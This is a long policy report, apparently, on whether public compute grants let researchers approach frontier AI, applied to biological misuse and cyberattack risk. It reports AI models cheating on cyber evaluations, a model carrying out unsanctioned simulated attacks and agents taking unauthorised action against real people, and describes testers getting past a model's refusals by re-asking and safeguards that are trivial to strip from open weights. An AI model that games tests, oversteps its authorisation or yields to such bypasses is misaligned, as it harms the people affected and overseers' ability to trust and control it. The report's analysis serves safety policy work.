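| Epoch AI, May 2026, general ability | best at each date in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, general ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
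| AISI, July 2026, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the download wins

Even if open-weight models are twice as far behind the frontier as public tests suggest, a freely downloadable one is ahead of anything a grant-holder is likely to train. The largest public award, AuroraGPT's, lags the frontier by 1.4 years at the middle efficiency rate, assuming a single successful run.

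Developers of open models use more compute than almost any grant provides. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download for free, took 9.7e24 FLOP to train. That is five and a half times the compute in the largest British grant and about as much as the EU's entire prize for EUROPA.

Open-weight models also perform better than the lag formula predicts from their compute. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 after using about 5.8e24 FLOP, by Epoch's estimate. For that much compute at that date, the formula gives a lag of 1.4 years at the middle rate. But Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, between Grok 4 (147.4) and GPT-5 (150.0), so its actual lag was about six months. DeepSeek-V3 also did better than the formula predicts. Training on stronger models' outputs, training towards popular tests and having experienced engineers could each explain part of the difference.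 The estimates for grants may therefore be too pessimistic for the very best teams. Still, Kimi K2.5 took 4.6 million H100-hours, more than three times the largest British grant, and a team that matched Moonshot's result would only have a model about as good as one that is already free.

### What a grant adds

Suppose a team has 100,000 GPU-hours, or 1.25e23 FLOP. If it trained a model from scratch, it would match the frontier of early 2024 at the middle rate. If it started from Amazon Ergo, it could instead continue the model's training on its own material. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any token, so by the six-operations rule the grant covers

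1.25e23 / (6 × 55e9) ≈ 380 billion tokens

That is more text than most specialised fields have. In practice, the team would spend much of the grant on trials, and on reinforcement learning if it wanted to teach the model a new skill.

The team could also run the model without modifying it, keeping the team's data on the machine, or use it as a teacher for distillation. Some safety research needs access to the weights, as AISI says of its own work.

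Running a model takes compute every time. DeepSeek's overview of its inference system, from early 2025, reported that a server with eight H800 chips wrote about 14,800 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model R1. That is 1,850 per chip, so 100,000 GPU-hours would produce

100,000 × 3,600 × 1,850 ≈ 670 billion output tokens

At two operations per active parameter for each token, the reported speed is 14% of the chip's peak. At the same efficiency, a model with Ergo's 55 billion active parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion, would generate about 450 billion tokens. A real project might get half as many because the chips also have to process prompts, and a small team would probably run its servers less efficiently than DeepSeek does.

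If each answer takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 670 billion tokens are enough for 67 million answers. The same 670 billion tokens would be only about a twentieth of the data Domyn used to train its small model.

Software agents use tokens much faster because they reread their own history at every step. One of AISI's network attacks could use 100 million tokens, including those the model read and those it wrote. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude models. The British government values 100,000 GPU-hours at about £300,000, which would buy more than 6,500 such runs with GLM-5.2 or more than 250,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices are only a rough guide to how much computing time the same runs would need on a public machine.

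Memory is a harder limit for small grants. At one byte per parameter, Ergo's weights take up 1,100 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least 14 chips, which in practice means two servers of eight. A Gateway grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would run both servers for 26 days. GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, fits on one server, so the same grant would last 52 days. A team on a Gateway grant should therefore probably choose a smaller model than the best one available, which puts the team further behind the frontier.

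### When the training lag would matter again

If every developer stopped publishing weights today, Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay at the commercial level of September 2026. At the middle rate, the largest British grant, if it stayed the same size, would reach that level in about three years, at the end of 2029. This would take six and a half years at a rate of 3, and about a year and a half at 60. Until then the downloaded model would be the better one, and it would remain a useful starting point for further training.

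Companies look unlikely to stop publishing weights entirely, because firms in both China and the United States published strong ones in the last two months of 2026. But companies already commonly withhold some models. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, only through its own service, according to the table Epoch AI published with its measurement. Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary after its April 2026 debut but later published Muse Spark Open, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

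Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back weights because of danger. In August 2026 Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest cyber models. A two-week delay barely changes a lag of several months, but it sets a precedent for longer delays.

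Governments could restrict the publication of open weights, but the US government has mostly not done so. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models and reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restrictions on chips and distillation have a more immediate effect. The United States has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against developers who train on its models' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as a result, and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has already postponed releases for lack of chips. Nine months would still be shorter than the lag of any public award at the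 middle rate.

For some projects, such as the Oak Ridge turbulence model and the one for veterans' health records, there is little worth downloading, so the quality of the model depends on the size of the grant. Specialised biological models also need separate treatment. Open models' weaknesses in general skills are a smaller problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind the frontier on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. That lag is longer than their average, but the result is still far better than a grant-holder could achieve alone.

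The training lag would also matter for dangerous uses if developers could build safety measures into weights that users could not remove, but users can get around the present measures. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without objecting. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring and user bans don't work on a private machine. CAISI says the same of any model that users host themselves, however well it resists hostile prompts.

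Instead of relying on refusals, which can be removed, a developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone who wanted the missing knowledge would have to train it in, and a grant of 100,000 GPU-hours is enough for further training on hundreds of billions of tokens. Compute would probably not stop them, but they would also need the right data and the skill to use it.

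## Biological misuse: when a fixed capability level comes within reach

For most uses, a two-year-old model is somewhat worse than a new one, but a model that could help a novice work towards a biological weapon in 2025 would be just as dangerous in 2028, however much the best models had improved. A fixed threshold is a capability level whose danger does not fall as the frontier advances. For a fixed threshold, the arrival delay matters more than the lag.

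In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began treating their models as close to a threshold for biological misuse. At the middle efficiency rate, the largest British compute grant could be enough to train a model at the July 2025 frontier from about the start of 2028. However, the 2025 models may not have crossed the threshold, and by early 2026 anyone could download a model of similar general ability.

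Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes "frontier targets", which concern who is building the most advanced systems, from "fixed-capability targets", which aim to keep a given level of capability out of everyone's hands. A government can pursue a frontier target by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. For a fixed-capability target, it has to watch more people every year, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under scrutiny.

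### Precautionary judgements by developers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is a set of protections against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Smaller models called classifiers screen questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous requests. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

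Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy requires them when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic also wanted to test and improve the protections before it was required to use them.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web for a user. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. It used almost the same words about the reasoning version of GPT-5 that August.

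By 2026 Anthropic was using two levels for chemical and biological risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1, and later the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 as well. So a level of help that Anthropic suspected only its best model of providing in 2025 had reached its mid-priced range by the autumn of 2026.

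Anthropic has not judged any of these models to be CB-2, though it has become less sure. In June 2026 it called its decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it decided that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

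In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes results from Anthropic's tests of its November model, which gave teams 16 hours for a research task. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report for any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and at calculation, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is not CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed the decision.

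OpenAI's results from the same month are similar. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites a test in which two leading pandemic scientists used GPT-6.2 Astra without its refusals to look for ideas for new threats. They found it weak at combining known biology into anything novel. OpenAI also published a test of how much simulated laboratory work the model can do alone, but has not yet set a score that would count as worrying.

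These thresholds are less fixed in practice than in principle, for two reasons. First, Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old wording concerned help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Second, the reviewers at MCNAIR note that Anthropic relied heavily on tests run by people when it judged Mythos 5.1. Such tests are slow to repeat, so a public computing programme would struggle to apply them to a model trained by a grant-holder.

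A precautionary designation marks the date when a company could no longer rule a capability out, which may be well before the capability arrives. Too much caution mainly hinders biologists. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Anthropic's November model, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, although organisations can apply for access to the less restricted version.

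### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One large experiment, run while the companies were making these decisions, tested whether the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

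The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other half to use the internet without AI. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, two of the models that the companies had flagged. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large handicap from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 40% and 19%, and both groups did far worse. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

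The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants with AI rated it lower at the end than in the second week.

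Some of the failures came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the American research institute RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task that needed planning at a computer before any hands-on work, 60 people in the AI group had ordered materials. The original coding put 56 of them on the right track, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Models released in 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions.

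That makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, although the 29 may have been more able than the rest, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard.

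Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and were given simplified versions of several tasks. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as an estimate of the worst case. Still, the trial makes it plausible that the models of July 2025 were below the novice threshold, which would make every arrival date counted from that month later.

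### From July 2025 to a grant-sized run

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the training compute of the models it flagged. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5e26 FLOP, stands in for them here because xAI released it in the same month as ChatGPT agent. The largest British grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, comes to about 1.75e24 FLOP, so the gap is a factor of 286. With a flat grant, the arrival delay is the logarithm of that gap divided by the logarithm of the efficiency rate:

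ln 286 / ln 10 = 5.66 / 2.30 ≈ 2.5 years

The delay is 5.1 years at a rate of 3 and 1.4 years at a rate of 60. The table gives the resulting dates for this grant and three other awards, assuming each stays at its present size and goes into a single successful run.

| Award | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, 10,000 GPU-hours | early 2035 | early 2030 | early 2028 |
| Largest UK grant, 1.4 million | autumn 2030 | start of 2028 | late 2026 |
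| EUROPA's prize, 8.2 million | early 2029 | spring 2027 | mid-2026 |
| AuroraGPT, 15 million | mid-2028 | December 2026 | spring 2026 |

Grok 4 probably used too much compute to be a good stand-in. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5e26 FLOP. From that starting point, the largest British grant would be enough to match Opus 4 in mid-2029 if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and in spring 2027 if it falls 10-fold. At 60-fold, it would have been enough in mid-2026.

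Most other corrections make the dates later. At the middle rate, a tenfold handicap in efficiency adds a year, and quotas that spread a grant over a year add about 0.8 years. If the novice threshold lay at the frontier of July 2026 instead of July 2025, the middle date would be 1.7 years later, in autumn 2029, because the frontier model to match would be five times as large. If British awards grew 1.8-fold a year from now on, the middle date would be only two or three months earlier.

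A middle rate of 10 may also be too fast for this capability. Small models have improved slowly on tests of broad knowledge, and advice on biology draws on many facts. At a rate of 5, the largest British grant would reach the July 2025 level in early 2029.

These dates assume that nobody publishes a model at that level first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had reached that level in general ability by January 2026. This seems to carry over to biology, though general ability need not. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team tested several open-weight models and found them comparable to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". A person looking for the help that worried OpenAI in 2025 therefore does not need a grant of a million GPU-hours. The arrival dates matter for capabilities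 that every open developer withholds, and CB-2 might become one of those.

Guerra also argues that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process. An attacker still has to obtain materials and then make, test and release something. Nobody has a good way of testing how much AI helps across the whole process.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

The designations by Anthropic and OpenAI concern general models that give advice in words. Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new sequences, so we can infer little about them from the lag behind the commercial frontier. The best known are Evo 2, which works with DNA, and ESM3, which works with proteins. The usual estimate for training either is 1e24 FLOP, an unconfirmed order-of-magnitude figure.

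If that figure is right, one such run takes about 800,000 GPU-hours. The largest British grant could cover it with more than 40% of its hours left over, EUROPA's prize could cover ten, and AuroraGPT's award could cover 18. Even if the real figure were 3e24 FLOP, the British grant would fall short by less than a factor of two, a gap that six months of progress at the low efficiency rate would close. Britain has already given the start-up Prima Mente a grant of about this size for a biology model.

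Much smaller runs can matter too. Heim and Pilz note that a specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help a weapons developer without needing much compute. This is an exception to their argument that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says that a fairly light existing model can design new viruses that attack bacteria after further training on detailed genetic or structural data.

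Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the presenter calls the work a warning sign but stresses that these viruses infect bacteria, not humans. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense goes further. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, it holds that AI can already design novel biological threats and might design some that investigators could not trace.

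Turning a biological design into a weapon still takes much more work, and trained biologists get much more out of sequence models than novices do, so these tools are a worry mainly in the hands of people who already have a laboratory. Limits on compute are unlikely to stop such people, however fast efficiency improves, because an ordinary large grant can already cover the amount needed. Controlling the most sensitive training data, and who can turn a sequence into physical DNA, would do more.

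### Whether anybody screens the proposals

ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* advertised UKRI's largest public route to compute, the *AI open access call*, to people working on AI and engineering biology. Applicants act as the assessors, each reading up to five proposals and scoring them on four criteria. One criterion is ethics and responsible innovation, including how the team would manage any issues. The application also has an unscored section on trusted research.

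The published rules include no separate check for biological misuse. A reviewer from materials science or fusion might give a proposal on viral proteins a good mark for ethics without knowing what to look for. UKRI and the government department make the final decision and could catch a problem, but the rules do not say that anyone with biosecurity expertise takes part.

Adding such a check should take little work, because the call can support at most 160 projects and only some of them involve biology. A specialist could read those before the work starts and ask whether the team plans to train on data about human pathogens and whether it will publish the model. Small Gateway awards are harder to check because UKRI decides on them quickly. A question on the form about pathogen data would at least let UKRI send the relevant applications to a specialist.

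An outsider with violent intentions is unlikely to apply for a national supercomputer through a named university lecturer when downloading a model is easier and anonymous. Screening is more useful against trained insiders and against well-meaning teams that publish risky models. As an example of the first, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The second is a concern because public support normally requires open publication, as in the EU's competition, where the winner must release its weights, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

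The government owns the machines and already reviews applications before granting time on them. Restricting access to publicly allocated compute therefore largely avoids the strongest objection to compute restrictions, which is that they would require monitoring ever smaller private actors.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues against trying to prevent proliferation permanently, an approach Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using tracked chips, locked-down weights and technical safeguards. As the compute needed for a capability falls, such a regime would have to become more invasive and would work less well. She favours temporarily delaying open releases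 and improving forecasts of which capabilities are coming, because both lengthen the buffer.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the general form of this argument. Most AI safety policy tries to change which capabilities exist or who has them. The number of actors who can train a given model keeps growing, and by 2024 they could count 29 organisations that had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability while taking its spread as given, and they divide it into three kinds:

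- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. In biology, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA.
- Defence reduces the chance that an attempt causes harm, for example with protective equipment and early detection of disease.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly.

The biological examples follow Toner's list of measures, which she presents as a sketch, not expert advice. RAND's strategy similarly combines limits on dangerous information, control of materials, early detection, and a rapid response that can also identify the attacker. Bernardi and colleagues add that adaptation does not restrict legitimate users. Removing virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and people working on treatments.

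The time left depends on whether someone can download a model or has to train one. For someone who can download a model, the buffer for the novice threshold has closed, if the mid-2025 models crossed that threshold at all. Toner counted the buffer as already open in early 2025, when OpenAI described its Deep Research tool as being on the cusp of helping novices. For someone who has to train a model on the largest British compute grant, about a year remains at the middle rate, nearly four years at the low rate, and no time at the high rate.

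A new capability would start a new buffer. Suppose a developer announced a CB-2 model in December 2026 and no open-weight developer matched it. At the middle rate, the largest British grant would catch up in 2.8 years (autumn 2029) if the model took 1e27 FLOP to train, the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, and in 3.4 years (spring 2030) if it took 4.9e27 FLOP, the figure from the fivefold line. If an open-weight developer matched it after the usual three to six months, the buffer would close by the middle of 2027.

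Governments have been slower than that. President Biden's executive order on AI included rules on screening DNA orders in October 2023, and Homeland Security Newswire was still listing news of new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA in November 2026. Screening, one of the more obvious measures, has therefore taken at least three years, longer than the middle delay for the July 2025 frontier. In 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Stockpiling masks takes less time than rewriting rules, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses will probably take longer.

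Time may also help less in biology than in other fields. Heim and Pilz suggest that some domains, including biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that defenders with better models still cannot prevent harm. For such capabilities, they want governments to develop ways of delaying the spread, including tighter control of compute, well before it starts. Toner accepts that her approach may fail if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much more dangerous.

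## Cyberattack capability: when defenders have newer models

At the middle efficiency rate, the largest British grant (1.4 million GPU-hours) would be enough around the end of 2029 to train a model comparable to the best of September 2026. By then, a company defending its network could be using models three years newer, and could have spent those years fixing the flaws that a 2026 model can find. The threshold for dangerous cyberattack capability is therefore relative to what defenders have by the time attackers reach it, whereas a level of help in biology that was dangerous in 2025 stays dangerous.

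Suppose attackers get a new capability D years after it first appears, defenders get it after d years, and defenders then need r years to find and fix the weaknesses it exposes. Defenders are ready in time if

**D − d > r**

D is the arrival delay for attackers who have to train their own model and the open-weight lag for those who can download one. The condition is a simplification, because new software brings new flaws and an attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw.

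### From beginner tasks to a hardened network

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded on 73% of them.

Developers' own risk ratings rose over the same period. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" for cyber risk if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the process of finding and exploiting serious flaws. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

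| Date (2026) | Model | Rating or test result |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | first model OpenAI launched as High |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | first to finish AISI's 32-step network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | finished the same test in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10, and first to finish a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 |
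| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 on the 32-step test |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | first model OpenAI rated Critical |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly as a precaution, according to the model's system card, much as it had done for biology. OpenAI announced the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra*, two days before it began releasing the model. Irregular, a testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, solved 34.

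AISI's 32-step test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. It had no active defenders, the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI had built a route through the network for them to find. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

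This test also had limits, since AISI switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no human defence team. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

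The pace of progress is harder to measure than individual results. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimate depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do. But AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations by July 2026, so some apparent successes may not reflect hacking skill.

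### When a grant could train a model like Astra

The fivefold growth line puts the frontier of September 2026 at 3.3e27 FLOP, or 1,870 times the largest British grant. With a flat grant, the arrival delay at the middle rate is

ln 1,870 / ln 10 = 7.53 / 2.30 ≈ 3.3 years

The table also covers two lower values for the frontier, because OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute.

| Frontier compute in September 2026 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 60 |
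|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3e27 FLOP (fivefold line) | 6.9 years, mid-2033 | 3.3 years, end of 2029 | 1.8 years, mid-2028 |
| 1e27 (reported for Astra) | 5.8 years, mid-2032 | 2.8 years, mid-2029 | 1.6 years, spring 2028 |
| 5e26 (no growth since Grok 4) | 5.1 years, late 2031 | 2.5 years, early 2029 | 1.4 years, early 2028 |

At the middle rate, uncertainty about Astra's compute moves the date by less than a year. A tenfold efficiency disadvantage and a quota that spread the grant over a year would together move the date in the first row from the end of 2029 to late 2031.

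The middle rate may suit hacking better than biology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards cyber skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. Small models have caught up faster on skills than on knowledge, so a grant-holder might catch up sooner in hacking than in biology.

Defenders would have newer models by then. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 8 months, the newest models would handle tasks about 30 times as long after 3.3 years. If it doubled every 4.7 months, they would handle tasks about 300 times as long. AISI does not offer its trend as a forecast, and 3.3 years is a long time to extrapolate it. But even at the slower rate, an attacker with a grant-trained model would be far behind a defender with a current one.

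Attackers who download a model are much closer to the frontier. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step test about three months after Mythos Preview first did. However, CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older than K3, reached step 16. K3 was also much worse than the leading models at turning a known flaw into a working attack. On 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

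AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months before open-weight models matched earlier frontier models. At that pace, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, though the latest jumps in capability may take longer to copy.

### The case for a head start

Pilz and colleagues see the time before a capability spreads as a chance to prepare. The leading developers can test for the capability and warn governments. They can also use their stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them.

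Defenders would keep part of this advantage even if models stopped improving. The leading companies also have far more chips for running models, so they could search more software for vulnerabilities, and search it more often, than an attacker with an equally good model.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The developer must notice the capability. Without thorough testing, a company may release a model before it knows what the model can do.
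- The defender's model must be well ahead of the attacker's. Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to be largest against individuals and much smaller against hostile states or careless companies.
- Defenders need permission to act. A tool that protects a network has to get inside it and sometimes make changes without waiting for a person. Companies may also not build such tools unless a government pays for them.
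- The developer must be able to control the model.

The last condition now looks harder to meet than it did when the paper was written. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In an earlier incident, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A hospital that lets such a model search its network for weaknesses risks the model taking unauthorised action itself.

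Restricted access programmes try to give defenders this head start. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September. OpenAI said at launch that it would widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. For an organisation inside such a programme, *d* is close to zero. An organisation outside it may have to wait for an open-weight model, which attackers get on the same day. It then has no head start unless its software suppliers are in the programme and fix their products.

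A head start could be cheap to use. A median run costs $168, so testing a network like Zero Energy every week would cost less than $9,000 a year, though testing a large company's network would cost more. The British government values its largest compute grant at £4.4 million, which would pay for more than 26,000 such runs. For defence, buying time on the newest model is a much better use of that money than training a model that is years out of date.

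### How fast defenders can fix things

After defenders find a flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. If the maker takes two months and an organisation takes another two, a four-month head start is gone. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so an organisation that installs it late can be worse off than before anyone found the flaw.

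The NCSC's advice on Zero Energy was to identify and fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems "within hours, not days". In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, it had already told organisations to expect a wave of fixes for decades of neglected problems. The better the defenders' models are at finding flaws, the bigger this wave will be. A small council or hospital trust with a few technical staff could easily fall behind on installing fixes, even if its suppliers do everything right.

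Some systems will never get a fix. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that energy companies and other critical services still depend on old equipment that its makers never designed for the internet. For these systems *r* is effectively infinite, so no head start is long enough. The NCSC advises taking them offline if their owners cannot update or monitor them properly.

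Software fixes also address only part of the problem. ITPro reports from the NCSC's annual review that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote-access services. Better models for finding flaws do little against phishing or a stolen password. The NCSC recommends measures that work whichever model the attacker has, such as passkeys in place of passwords and tested backups.

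In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks. It helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. It expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. Those attacks would come sooner than a flat grant could train a model like Astra at the middle rate, and states have their own computers, so they would not need the grant. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attackers have already hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

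A delay of 3.3 years would therefore give most organisations time to fix the flaws a 2026 model can find, except those in equipment they cannot update. A delay of 4 to 7 months would be enough only for organisations that already install fixes quickly.

### Two arguments about a closing window

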